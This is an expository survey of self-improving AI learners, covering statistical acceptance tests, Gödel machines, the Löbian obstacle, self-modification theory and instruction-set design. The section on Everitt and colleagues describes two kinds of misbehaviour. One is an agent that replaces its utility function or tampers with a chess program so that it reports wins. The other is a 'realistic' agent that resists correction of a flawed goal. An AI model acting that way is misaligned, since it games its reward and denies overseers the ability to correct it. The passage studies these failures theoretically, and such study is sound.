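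In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) describes a broader version of this problem. Most learning guarantees assume that the agent's data, its evaluator and the set of options it searches come from outside the agent, but some agents produce all three themselves. Sengupta adds that breaking a theorem's assumptions does not make its conclusion false. For example, repeated retraining can still converge under suitable conditions if each change to the policy shifts the data only slightly.

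### Testing each change statistically

Recent acceptance tests mostly avoid the single-life problem by using repeatable tasks. In many systems that use these tests, a language model stays fixed while the agent changes its instructions, tools or surrounding code. The old and new versions of the agent can attempt the same tasks, which gives far more evidence about each change than the reward from a single stretch of experience.

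ZayxShawn's test treats the comparison as a bet. It starts with a stake of 1 and ignores tasks on which both versions succeed or both fail. The stake grows by half whenever only the new version succeeds and halves whenever only the old one does. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The agent accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins for the new version, and rejects it if the tasks run out first. The agent can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, because the 1 in 20 limit holds however often it checks the result.

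In the experiments, this test accepted almost no changes when no real gain was available, and it reliably detected the large gain that had been planted. It is less suited to detecting small gains. If the new version wins 60% of the tasks on which the two differ, the stake tends to shrink, because a loss shrinks it by more than a win grows it. The new version must win about 63% of these tasks for the stake to tend to grow, and below that, more data usually doesn't help.

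The 1-in-20 limit also applies to each change separately. An agent that tests 100 useless changes may accept about five. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit for the whole run instead. Their method takes its name from the Gödel machine, which requires a proof before each change, but accepts statistical evidence in place of a proof. The designer chooses a total error probability $\delta$, and the $k$-th test may use only

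$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

These shares never add up to more than $\delta$, so the chance of accepting even one useless or harmful change during the run is at most $\delta$. This requires each test to be valid given everything that happened before it. If $\delta$ is 5%, the first test may use 2.5%, but the tenth may use only about 0.045%. In betting terms, the stake must reach 40 in the first test and 2,200 in the tenth.

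Later improvements are therefore easy to miss. Wu and colleagues calculated that one of their tests, given at most 512 observations, would detect a modest improvement 29% of the time at an error level of 5%, but less than 5% of the time at the stricter level used for the tenth test. Even the best possible test would detect it only about 15% of the time at that stricter level.

They also compared acceptance rules on a numerical problem where the true value of every setting was known. The table shows the results of 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each.

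| Acceptance rule | Runs with a useless or harmful change | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after a brief trial | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Separate 5% limit for each test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Limit for the whole run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Careful testing prevented errors, but it raised the final success rate by only about two percentage points and required more than eight times as many comparisons. The limit for the whole run had no measurable advantage over separate limits. In a set of simulated tasks, however, it reduced the share of runs with errors from 3–4% to about 0.2%, though almost all the errors it prevented involved changes with no effect. It also rejected more of the useful changes and ended with lower scores.

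A test that rejects every change is perfectly safe by this measure, and a strict test can come close to rejecting everything. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) tested two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine on language-model agents, using three benchmarks and two models. One version never accepted a change, and the other accepted three in 30 runs. The agents had only 200 validation examples, and with that many, the simplest test that Wu and colleagues describe would require a measured gain of about 19 percentage points at an error level of 2.5%.

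Gao and colleagues instead limit the expected share of accepted changes that are bad. As the agent accepts more changes, it can make more mistakes without exceeding this limit, so the test doesn't have to become as strict over time. Their method, TRUST, also adjusts for reusing validation examples, but the designer has to guess how large the adjustment should be.

Performance can still decline under the formal guarantee. In the main experiments, a change counted as bad only if it lowered the true score by at least 10 percentage points, and the limit allowed an expected 30% of accepted changes to be that bad. Several smaller losses could therefore add up without exceeding that limit. Wu and colleagues note that researchers had already studied this kind of gradual decline, called "bio-creep", in medical software that receives repeated updates.

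In practice, TRUST did much better than its guarantee. Only 2.78% of the changes it accepted failed to improve the score on held-out questions, compared with 45.59% under the simple rule of accepting any change that raises the validation score. But the average final gains were close, at 24.8 points for TRUST and 23.6 for the simple rule, which did better in two of the six settings. TRUST avoided large setbacks but accepted only 11 to 21% of the genuine improvements, while the simple rule accepted 38 to 60%. These experiments are stronger evidence that statistical tests protect against occasional damage than that they lead to higher scores.

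### Improvements too small to confirm

A test can also stop a learner from improving while improvement is still possible. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule that requires a gain on tasks where the agent fails and limits how much its results may change on tasks where it succeeds. If the gain outweighs the largest loss the limit permits, after allowing for measurement error, the change improves the agent overall. The paper proves that, with high probability, these guaranteed gains add up over a series of changes, as long as the mix of tasks stays the same and the agent is evaluated afresh after each change.

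The rule stops working when the agent's average score reaches a ceiling of

$$1-(1-Z)\,\delta-\varepsilon,$$

where $Z$ is the agent's failure rate, $\delta$ is now the permitted average change on tasks it already solves, and $\varepsilon$ is the combined measurement error. Suppose an agent solves 90% of its tasks, the permitted change is 0.05 and the measurement error is 0.06. The ceiling is then 0.895, slightly below the agent's current score of 0.90. The rule could not confirm even a change that fixed every remaining failure. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's own losses, instead of assuming the largest permitted loss, can raise the ceiling. But as the remaining gains get smaller, confirming them can require more and more evaluation.

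Sengupta designed a statistical test for changes to an agent's surrounding software, but left it out of the live coding experiments because it took too long. Sengupta reports that one model solved four more of the 52 tasks and another solved five more, but these gains do not show how well the test works.

### Changes that pay off later

Comparing the old and new versions directly can also reject a change that would become useful only after a later one. In the two-cell world, versions with and without an unused memory bit would perform identically, so ZayxShawn's stake would stay at 1 until the tasks ran out, and the test would reject the bit. The success-story algorithm can keep such a change if a later one uses it in time. A statistical test could do so only if something proposed both changes together.

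Conversely, Cai and colleagues construct a case in which an agent's first change improves its score but leaves it unable to produce any further change that meets their requirements. A direct comparison would favour this change. The success-story algorithm would probably keep it too, because reward rose and the algorithm's record doesn't include the later improvements that the learner missed. Wu and colleagues make clear that their test does not compare all the possible consequences of accepting a change with all those of rejecting it.

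## Would requiring a proof before each change help?

A proof can be about the learner's whole future, so it could show something a test on past experience can't: whether a change will make a better one possible later or block it. The learner would also have the proof before making the change. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a learner that may rewrite any part of its software, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed formal statements about their own provability.

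### The parts of the machine

The initial program has two parts that share the computer's time. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learner, such as a Q-learner. The other searches for proofs.

The designer also supplies a utility function, which defines what the machine should achieve. Typically it is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

$$u(s,\mathit{Env}) = E_\mu\!\left[\,\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s,\mathit{Env}\right]$$

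Here $s$ is the complete internal state of the machine, $\mathit{Env}$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. The distribution $\mu$ describes how the environment responds, and the designer may know only that it belongs to some set of possibilities. Searching for proofs uses up part of the machine's life, which leaves less time to earn reward.

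The proofs start from axioms, which are statements the machine accepts without proof. They describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's state, and what it costs
- the initial program itself, which is possible without circularity because a program can contain a description of its own code
- what the designer knows about the environment, and which inputs count as reward
- the utility function
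- the standard rules of arithmetic and probability.

The proof searcher uses a variant of Levin search to try out programs that write proofs. Such a program can add a line to a proof only by stating an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording part of the machine's current state. This keeps invalid steps out of the proofs while still letting the machine use what it has observed.

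The program also proposes a rewrite of the machine's software. The machine carries out the rewrite only if the proof ends with a statement of this form:

$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) \;>\; u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1)$$

The time $t_1$ lies slightly in the future, because checking the result and making the switch take time.

### Why the machine doesn't settle for too little

Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 per step. If it carries on, its search will find a rewrite in 100 steps that earns 5 per step, so it will earn 100 + 900 × 5, or 4,600. A rewrite that earns 2 per step but deletes the proof searcher would bring in only 2,000, so the required statement is false. A rewrite that also earns 2 per step but leaves the search running at the same speed would bring in 100 × 2 + 900 × 5, or 4,700, so the machine should accept it if it can find the proof. The success-story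 algorithm would keep either rewrite at first, because both double the reward rate.

In Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, not switching means that the present program keeps running, including its search for rewrites. The value of not switching therefore already includes the value of any rewrite the search would find later. If the machine proves that switching now is better, and its axioms are consistent, then switching now has a higher utility than waiting for any alternative the search would produce.

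The proof must also account for every later self-change that the rewrite makes more or less likely. Schmidhuber argues that the machine therefore needs no separate levels for learning, learning to learn, and so on. Its acceptance rule doesn't need permanent protection either. The machine may replace that rule, its proof searcher or even its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the current utility function.

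### What "optimal" is relative to

The theorem compares a rewrite with what the current search would otherwise find, not with the best program that exists. The worse the search, the easier it is for a rewrite to count as "globally optimal". If the search would find nothing else during the machine's lifetime, a rewrite that raises its reward by 1% qualifies.

The theorem also takes the utility function as given, and it assumes only that the axioms are consistent. For a rewrite to help in the real world, the axioms must be true. Suppose the axioms include the false claim that pressing a lever always gives a reward of 1. The machine could prove that it should press the lever for as long as it runs, and that it should delete its proof searcher to press faster.

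In the two-cell world, a designer who knows that the cells alternate can add this as an axiom. The machine can then easily prove that one bit of memory would raise its expected reward from 0.5 to 1 per step. But suppose the designer believes the Markov assumption and adds an axiom that the same move always gives the same reward for the same input. The machine goes left twice and receives 1 and then 0. Once it records these rewards, they contradict the axiom. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could now prove that any rewrite is useful.

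Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some contradictions of this kind. An axiom that each move succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability would fit the mixed results, but it would also imply that remembering the last cell is useless, so the axioms would give no grounds for adding the bit the machine needs. The designer can avoid such mistakes by assuming less, for example by allowing every computable environment, but then fewer useful conclusions follow from the axioms. The Gödel machine therefore still depends on the designer's assumptions, which the designer must write down, and it relies on them more heavily than the success-story algorithm does.

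### Improvements it cannot prove or afford

Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, leaves some true statements unprovable, however much computing power is available. A rewrite might therefore help even though the machine can't prove that it would. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore such rewrites, and that one can construct environments in which it never proves any rewrite useful.

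He replies that humans can't do much either if no proof exists. But most people who improve a program rely on tests, so a missing proof doesn't stop them. The machine can't keep a change just because it seems to have worked. It can act on uncertain evidence, but only if it can prove from its axioms that the expected reward is higher.

The time needed to find a proof is a more immediate obstacle. The proof searcher's running time has the same enormous constant factor as Levin search. If the shortest program that produces a useful proof has 15 instructions, drawn from a set of 20 equally likely ones, a search phase long enough to include it could take about 1,000 years at a billion steps per second.

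Some proofs should be short. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast. The machine only has to prove that the time saved is worth more than the time the change takes, so it doesn't need to calculate its expected reward exactly. However, this example has another problem.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A faster proof searcher is valuable because it finds good rewrites sooner. To prove this in general, the machine must show that any rewrite its successor proves helpful really does help, without seeing the rewrite or the proof.

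Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied this step in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They call agents "tiling" if each can approve a successor much like itself, which can approve another, and so on. In the simplest version, an agent acts only if it has proved in a formal system $T$ that the action is safe. It can read its successor's code and confirm that the successor follows the same rule. But to conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it must also accept that whatever $T$ proves about safety is true. An agent that itself reasons in $T$ can't accept this in general.

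The obstacle is Löb's theorem. If $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true", then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself: "If $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$ is true."

1. Suppose $T$ proves $L$. It can check that proof, so it also proves that it proves $L$. Together these give $\varphi$. A proof of $L$ therefore leads to a proof of $\varphi$, and $T$ can establish this fact itself.
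2. Suppose $T$ also accepts that its proofs of $\varphi$ are reliable. It can then conclude that if it proves $L$, then $\varphi$ is true.
3. This conclusion is $L$ itself, so $T$ has now proved $L$.
4. It can check this proof as well, and so it proves $\varphi$.

The argument works for any statement $\varphi$, so a system that trusted all its own proofs would prove everything, including that a disastrous rewrite is safe. The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow such self-referring sentences, and proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

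How much the obstacle limits a Gödel machine depends on the rewrite. In the earlier example, one rewrite raised the reward to 2 per step and left the search alone. The machine could prove that everything afterward would be the same with or without that rewrite, apart from the extra reward, without having to prove that its later rewrites were good. A rewrite that speeds up the search changes when those later rewrites happen, so to justify it the machine seems to have to rely on its own proofs in a way that Löb's theorem rules out. It might still find a special argument for a particular case.

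### Ways round the obstacle

A stronger formal system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. An agent could therefore reason in $T$ plus an axiom that $T$ is reliable, and build a successor that reasons in $T$. But each generation would reason in a weaker system than the last, and the agents would eventually run out of axioms to give up.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which this doesn't happen. One is an endless series of systems, each of which trusts the next under a condition that holds at every stage. No system in the series can prove that the condition always holds, which prevents the contradiction. But the construction also leads the systems in their example to the false conclusion that standard set theory is inconsistent. The other construction uses an unknown number $k$. An agent trusts its successor's proofs as long as $k$ is above zero, and the successor uses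 $k - 1$ in place of $k$. We can see from outside that $k$ could be as large as we like, but the agent can't prove that it is above zero, and it's unclear what $k$ would mean to a real agent.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) replaces provability with a notion of what an agent may legitimately assert, which follows weaker logical rules. A system can then affirm its own soundness in this weaker sense. But for a machine that rewrites its own code, this solution could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts, which would bring back the protected core that Schmidhuber's design was meant to do without.

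Trusting successors too easily causes a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must press a button eventually but doesn't mind when. It leaves the job to tomorrow's version of itself, which it trusts to do it. Each later version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button.

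Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that these results also apply only to limited decision procedures, such as those of an agent that only wants an outcome above some threshold. A Gödel machine maximises expected reward, so it needs more than these results provide.

### Machines that carry the name

Schmidhuber's paper reports no experiments. It ends with the practical question of which theorems a designer should add as axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them.

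Later systems named after the Gödel machine have mostly replaced the proof with less demanding checks. The Statistical Gödel Machine uses statistical tests, and the Darwin Gödel Machine tries out rewritten coding agents on benchmark tasks. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues also use coding agents that edit their own code, and describe the result as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine. These systems rewrite themselves without proofs, so their results don't test Schmidhuber's theorem.

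### Predicting a change without proving it

An agent could instead predict what each possible change to itself would do and choose the one with the best expected result. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses such agents. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and also the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The paper defines a policy as a map from the agent's entire history to an action. A policy can therefore include ordinary learning, so a Q-learner that updates its table is not modifying its policy in this sense.

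They describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that careful play earns 0.6 per step, that the agent would play carelessly and earn 0.1 after the change, and that the discount factor is 0.9. What the agent does depends on how it calculates the value of the change:

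| Type of agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | The current one | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The current one | The future one | 6 | 1 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse the change. The hedonistic agent makes it, because everything will look perfect afterwards. The ignorant agent is indifferent, because it doesn't realise the change will affect how it plays, and it may make the change by accident.

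Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. Adopting a policy that acted worse in some situation the agent might reach would lower its current expected utility, so an optimal agent wouldn't do it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code with the same behaviour. The Gödel machine's rule for replacing its utility function follows the same principle.

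The theorem assumes that the agent maximises perfectly, that it knows what each self-change will do, and that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about the world depend on the self-changes. It also does not cover every way to cheat. For example, the agent might leave its utility function alone and tamper with the chess program to make it report wins.

Keeping the same goal can also be a problem. If the designer made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist having it corrected. Such an agent may also remove its tendency to explore, because random exploratory moves usually lower its expected utility. If its model of the environment is wrong, the loss of exploration could make that error permanent.

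### When the agent makes small mistakes

One might expect an almost perfect agent to be almost as safe. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this depends on the kind of mistake. They keep Everitt's model but allow the agent's initial choice to fall short of the best possible expected utility by up to $\varepsilon$. By step $t$, the expected loss from then on can be as large as

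$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the most the agent could ever earn. A loss at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}$ times as much at the start. A distant disaster can therefore look like a small mistake.

Suppose one move always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, perfect play has a value of 10. An agent makes the good move for 44 steps, choosing a slightly different successor each time, but the last successor makes the bad move forever, so the agent earns nothing from step 45 on. Measured from the start, this reduces the plan's value by only $10 \times 0.9^{44}$, or about 0.097, which leaves it within 1% of perfect. With a discount factor of 0.99, a plan within 1% of perfect could collapse in the same way after about 460 steps.

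This is a worst case. A fixed policy could also contain instructions to behave badly after 44 steps. The contrast with fixed agents depends on assuming that a fixed agent stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best in every situation, while a self-modifying agent may hand over to a successor that doesn't. The loss matters only to someone who cares more about the distant future than the discount factor implies. Tětek and colleagues think this is likely, because designers often use discounting to make calculations manageable rather than because they care less about later results.

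Mistakes in what the agent knows don't grow in this way, provided it still maximises perfectly, because it keeps choosing successors that are optimal by the same slightly mistaken standards. If its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10, whether or not it can modify itself. If its predictions of the next observation are off by at most one percentage point, it loses at most about 1.65.

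The analysis does not consider corrections from outside the agent. Everitt's realistic agent would resist a correction to its goals, but it has no similar reason to resist one that improves its planning, which is the source of the growing errors.

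## How much depends on the instructions the designer supplies?

A Gödel machine can prove only what follows from its designer's axioms. A learner that judges changes by experience needs no axioms, but it must build all its behaviour, including its changes to itself, from its designer's instruction set. Depending on the set, it may find a useful program within minutes or not within any realistic lifetime. This is easy to see in an experiment from 1997, because the whole solution fits into six instructions.

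### Learning an eighth power

Schmidhuber and colleagues gave incremental self-improvement five functions to learn, from the easiest to the hardest:

$$x+y,\quad x+y-z,\quad (x+y-z)^2,\quad (x+y-z)^4,\quad (x+y-z)^8$$

At the start of each trial, the environment writes random values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ into work cells 0, 1 and 2. The learner receives no reward until the number in work cell 6 is within 0.0001 of the correct value. It then receives a reward of 1, and the trial ends.

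The learner used the set of seven instructions described earlier, which includes basic arithmetic and the self-change instruction IncProb. After about 100 million trials, in which it executed some 940 million instructions, it could compute the eighth power almost perfectly. This was its most probable program:

| Instruction | Number in work cell 6 afterwards |
|---|---|
| Sub(2, 1, 6) | $z-y$ |
| Sub(0, 6, 6) | $x-(z-y)$, which equals $x+y-z$ |
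| Mul(6, 6, 6) | $(x+y-z)^2$ |
| Mul(6, 6, 6) | $(x+y-z)^4$ |
| Mul(6, 6, 6) | $(x+y-z)^8$ |
| JumpHome | Unchanged; the program starts again |

In 15 of the program's 21 program cells, the right integer had reached the maximum probability, 0.994. The product of the reported probabilities implies that a single pass gives the right answer about 73% of the time. The program writes only to work cell 6, so the inputs are usually still there for another try after an error.

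### What the designers supplied

Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would need about $10^{17}$ trials to find a solution for the eighth power, which makes their learner about a billion times faster. But the learner had a good deal of help:

- It had the right arithmetic. With only addition, subtraction and copying, it could have computed nothing but sums and differences of its inputs, and the last three functions would have been impossible.
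- It met the functions in order of difficulty.
- The answer always had to appear in the same work cell, and the inputs always arrived in the same three.
- The experimenters fixed the evaluation schedule.

The order of the tasks probably helped most, because each function needs only one more instruction than the one before. Two of the 2,401 possible versions of an arithmetic instruction, Add(0, 1, 6) and Add(1, 0, 6), solve the first task, so a random draw succeeds about once in 1,200 attempts. Each later task needs one specific additional instruction, which a random draw produces about once in 2,401 attempts. A simple procedure that kept every correct instruction and searched only for the next would solve all five tasks in about 11,000 attempts.

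The experimenters also introduced each new function at a pace that depended on the learner's progress, raising its share of the trials by one percentage point whenever the learner's reward had sped up enough over the last two trials. The random search they used for comparison had to find the eighth power without these intermediate steps.

The estimate for random search also looks too high. The five arithmetic instructions consist of 20 integers, each with seven possible values, so finding one particular program would take an average of $7^{20}$, or about $8 \times 10^{16}$, attempts. But other programs work equally well. The learner could start with $x+y$, for example, or keep intermediate results in other cells, and the sign of $x+y-z$ doesn't matter because the power is even. Counting these variants gives about 25,000 working programs of five instructions, so random search would need about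 three trillion attempts. That still makes the learner tens of thousands of times faster than random search, rather than a billion times faster.

### Did it learn how to learn?

The learner began to use IncProb much more often soon after the start, then used it much less near the end of its life, when it had little left to learn. Schmidhuber and colleagues read this as a sign that the learner had adjusted its own rate of self-modification, first up and then down. They add that it is hard to tell how much the learner used self-changes to improve its use of self-changes, and that their plot gives only a vague idea.

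A simpler explanation for the fall is that once the program above has a high probability, the instruction pointer runs through arithmetic and jumps back, so it rarely executes anything else. Any learner that acquired this program would stop using IncProb, whether or not a lower rate of self-modification was useful in itself. The early rise is better evidence, but IncProb can raise its own probability, so its use could have grown for a while without doing any good.

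At the end, the stack held about 200 of the roughly 500,000 changes that the learner had made. Each entry presumably covers several IncProb calls, because bringing 21 cells to their final probabilities takes nearly 1,000 calls at 15% each. The stack grew and shrank as the tasks changed, which suggests that the algorithm removed changes that suited only the earlier functions. For instance, the obvious solution to the first task is an addition, but the final program contains none.

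The experiment shows that a learner can assemble a working program from reward alone, by changing its own probabilities, while its tasks change. To find out whether it also became better at learning, the experimenters would have needed to compare it with a second learner that had the same instructions, tasks and acceptance rule but could not alter its rate of self-modification. They report no such comparison.

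### The price of a missing instruction

Suppose a useful program has four steps, and the learner draws each step from nine equally likely instructions. The probability of drawing the program is $1/9^4$, or 1 in 6,561. If the designer instead supplies nine cruder instructions, and each original step takes four of them, the program has 16 steps. The probability of drawing it falls to $1/9^{16}$, which is lower by a factor of $9^{12}$, or about 280 billion.

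Levin search gives each program running time in proportion to its probability, so the search time grows by this same factor. If the program runs for 100 steps on a computer that executes a billion steps per second, the upper bound on the search time rises from 2.6 milliseconds to more than 23 years.

Superfluous instructions do much less harm than missing ones. If the designer doubles the original set to 18 instructions, the four-step program becomes only 16 times less likely. For short programs, at least, a designer who is unsure what the learner will need is better off supplying too many instructions than too few.

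The solution to the large 1997 maze is short because of this effect. Eight of the nine instructions make the agent walk until it meets an obstacle or an opening, and most of them then turn it. The ninth is the jump. The successful program, including the settings of its two jumps, had a probability of about 1 in 3.8 million. If the designers had supplied only "step forward", "turn left" and "turn right", the 127-step path would have required at least 127 correct choices in a row, with odds worse than 1 in $10^{60}$.

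The same instructions did not suit every learner. One of the Q-learners could see whether the neighbouring fields were blocked, but this did not help it avoid walls. Every instruction began with a walk, so in front of a wall every choice led to a collision. Schmidhuber and colleagues noticed this and gave it new instructions that turn first and then walk.

### Optimal up to a constant

The constant factor in the optimality result for Levin search depends on the programming language, which for these learners means the instruction set.

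The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can affect a string's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the string. If one universal language can run another's programs using a 100-bit interpreter, its shortest program for any string is at most 100 bits longer than the other's. When the shortest program has a million bits, 100 more make little difference to its length. But each extra bit halves a program's probability, so 100 extra bits can make a search $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times longer. The search is still theoretically "optimal" because this factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

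A poor choice of programming language does less harm in prediction. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that predicts the next item in a sequence using every program that fits the items so far, giving shorter programs more weight. When it predicts a yes-or-no sequence that some program generates, its total number of errors is at most proportional to the length of the shortest such program. A poor language therefore adds a limited number of errors, and after that the method is as good as any other. It can recover because it receives the correct answer every time, whatever it predicted.

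A learner that acts has no such protection, because it sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

### An ideal agent with a bad start

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff induction to action. It starts with a universal prior, which assigns a weight to every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It revises these weights as it observes the world, and it always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and AIXI doesn't modify itself. It is useful here as a limiting case, in which the learner has unlimited computing power and only its starting assumptions can restrict how well it does.

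Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. Their main example is a "dogmatic" prior, which makes AIXI follow almost any fixed policy the designer chooses. The designer picks a computable policy and a small number $\varepsilon$. The prior gives a high weight to an environment that looks normal as long as the agent follows the policy, but permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from it.

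In the two-cell world, for example, the policy could be always to go left, which earns 0.5 per step on average. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, AIXI gives the punishing environment a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or 10/11, and shares the remaining 1/11 among all the possibilities it would normally consider. Rewards can't exceed 1, so AIXI values going right at no more than 1/11, or about 0.09 per step, and goes left instead. As long as it does, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture of possibilities give the same predictions, so no observation can shift the weight between them, and AIXI never learns that it could earn 1 per step. It would try something else only if it expected the policy to earn less than about 0.1 per step in this case.

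The bias needed for this is small by the usual measure. According to Leike and Hutter's bound, the language behind such a prior needs at most four extra bits to run programs written in the original language, which would hardly matter for prediction.

A dogmatic AIXI can do worse than chance. Leike and Hutter describe a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. They consider a policy that gets only every third bit right. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior built around this policy follows it and scores 1/3, while random guessing would score 1/2. If the agent cares only about the next reward, however, the prior no longer keeps it on this policy, and it predicts well.

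Leike and Hutter construct another prior, under which an agent with a finite lifetime considers all actions equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds one that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time, from acting at all.

Nobody would choose such priors on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but they point out that no one has a satisfactory definition of a natural language. Requiring that the language be easy to translate into some reference language only moves the problem to choosing the reference language. Their proofs rule out a general guarantee that the choice of language is harmless, but they do not show how often a sensible choice goes wrong.

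More exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that one remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, in proportion to its weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. In the example, the agent would pick a hypothesis other than the punishing environment about once in every 11 picks, and it might then go right and discover its mistake. Leike and Hutter also mention BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whatever the language. But to achieve this it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and if the punishing environment is real, a single experiment ruins the agent permanently.

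A Bayesian agent can also overcome a bad prior without added exploration in one class of environments. These environments satisfy the Markov assumption and never trap the agent permanently, and the agent must look further and further ahead as it ages. This exception depends on some of the assumptions that self-modifying learners are supposed to do without.

### Instruction sets compared

The practical learners differ widely in how much of the problem their instructions have already solved.

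| Learner | Typical instructions | What the instructions already solve |
|---|---|---|
| Levin search in the 1997 mazes | Walk to the next opening and turn; repeat earlier instructions | Noticing junctions and repeating a routine |
| Agents in the key-and-door task | Turn towards your own key, your door or the goal | Recognising the objects that matter |
| Basic learner of Bossens and co-authors | One step north, east, south or west; arithmetic; conditional jumps | Knowing compass directions |
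| The same learner with a small network | Ask the network for a move; change one of its weights | Combining observations into a decision |
| The same learner with a deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN) | Let the Q-network act for a while; train it | Most of the learning |

Hand-made perception instructions like those of the key-and-door agents cover only objects the designer foresaw. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* adds that the earlier papers did not publish exactly how these instructions worked. But a learner that has to build perception from arithmetic may need far more program cells than it has. The small network that Bossens and his co-authors used in that paper has eight inputs, two layers of ten units and four outputs, so running it once takes at least 400 additions and multiplications. Written out without loops, these would fill about 1,600 program cells, and the learner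 had at most 100. A single instruction that runs the network replaces all of this arithmetic.

Replacing the small network with DRQN helped even more. But DRQN alone did about as well, so most of the gain evidently came from what the new instruction contained.

Even the number of copies of an instruction affects the learner's score. Extra copies of the two instructions that raise or lower a probability made self-changes more frequent at first, but didn't let the learner do anything new. In the difficult mazes with a fixed start, the extra copies raised the score of the learner with the small network from 0.041 to 0.069, where 1 is the best possible. In the easy mazes with a fixed start, they lowered the basic learner's score from 0.362 to 0.313. The paper gives no significance tests for these comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

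In his thesis, Bossens warns that human knowledge can limit a learner. He cites AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned by playing against itself and did better than a predecessor trained with expert knowledge. But AlphaZero's designers still gave it the rules of the game and a powerful search procedure, which would have been very hard for it to discover. They left out opinions about good moves, which it could work out for itself.

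### When can a learner correct its designer?

Every learner needs some bias, so supporters of self-modification can fairly argue that a bias the learner can revise is better than a fixed one. How much this helps depends on what is wrong with the learner's starting point.

The easiest error to correct is too low a probability for a useful instruction that the learner already has. This happened in the second maze experiment of 1997. The simplest program for the fifth goal ended with an instruction to walk until blocked and turn right. The best program for the sixth goal was the same except that it ended with a jump, but the learner's earlier success had made jumps unlikely at that point. When no rewards came, the success-story algorithm undid some of the learned changes, jumps became more likely again, and the learner found the sixth goal sooner. In this case, though, the bias came from the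 learner's own experience rather than from its designer. Undoing changes can only take the learner back to the designer's original probabilities. To improve on those, it has to find new changes that increase its reward.

If the useful instruction is missing, the learner must assemble it from smaller ones. This is realistic when each piece brings some reward, as in the function-learning experiment, where every new task was one instruction away from the last. Storing a solution and reusing it as a unit also helps. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reports that such reuse made its search 1,000 times faster. If the learner gets no reward until all 16 small steps are right, it faces the full factor of 280 billion, which its ability to modify itself doesn't reduce.

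A learner can't correct some errors because no combination of its instructions expresses the solution. With the 1997 maze instructions, for example, an agent can't solve a maze that requires it to turn round completely in a corridor. Similarly, a learner without multiplication would never have squared a number, however long it ran.

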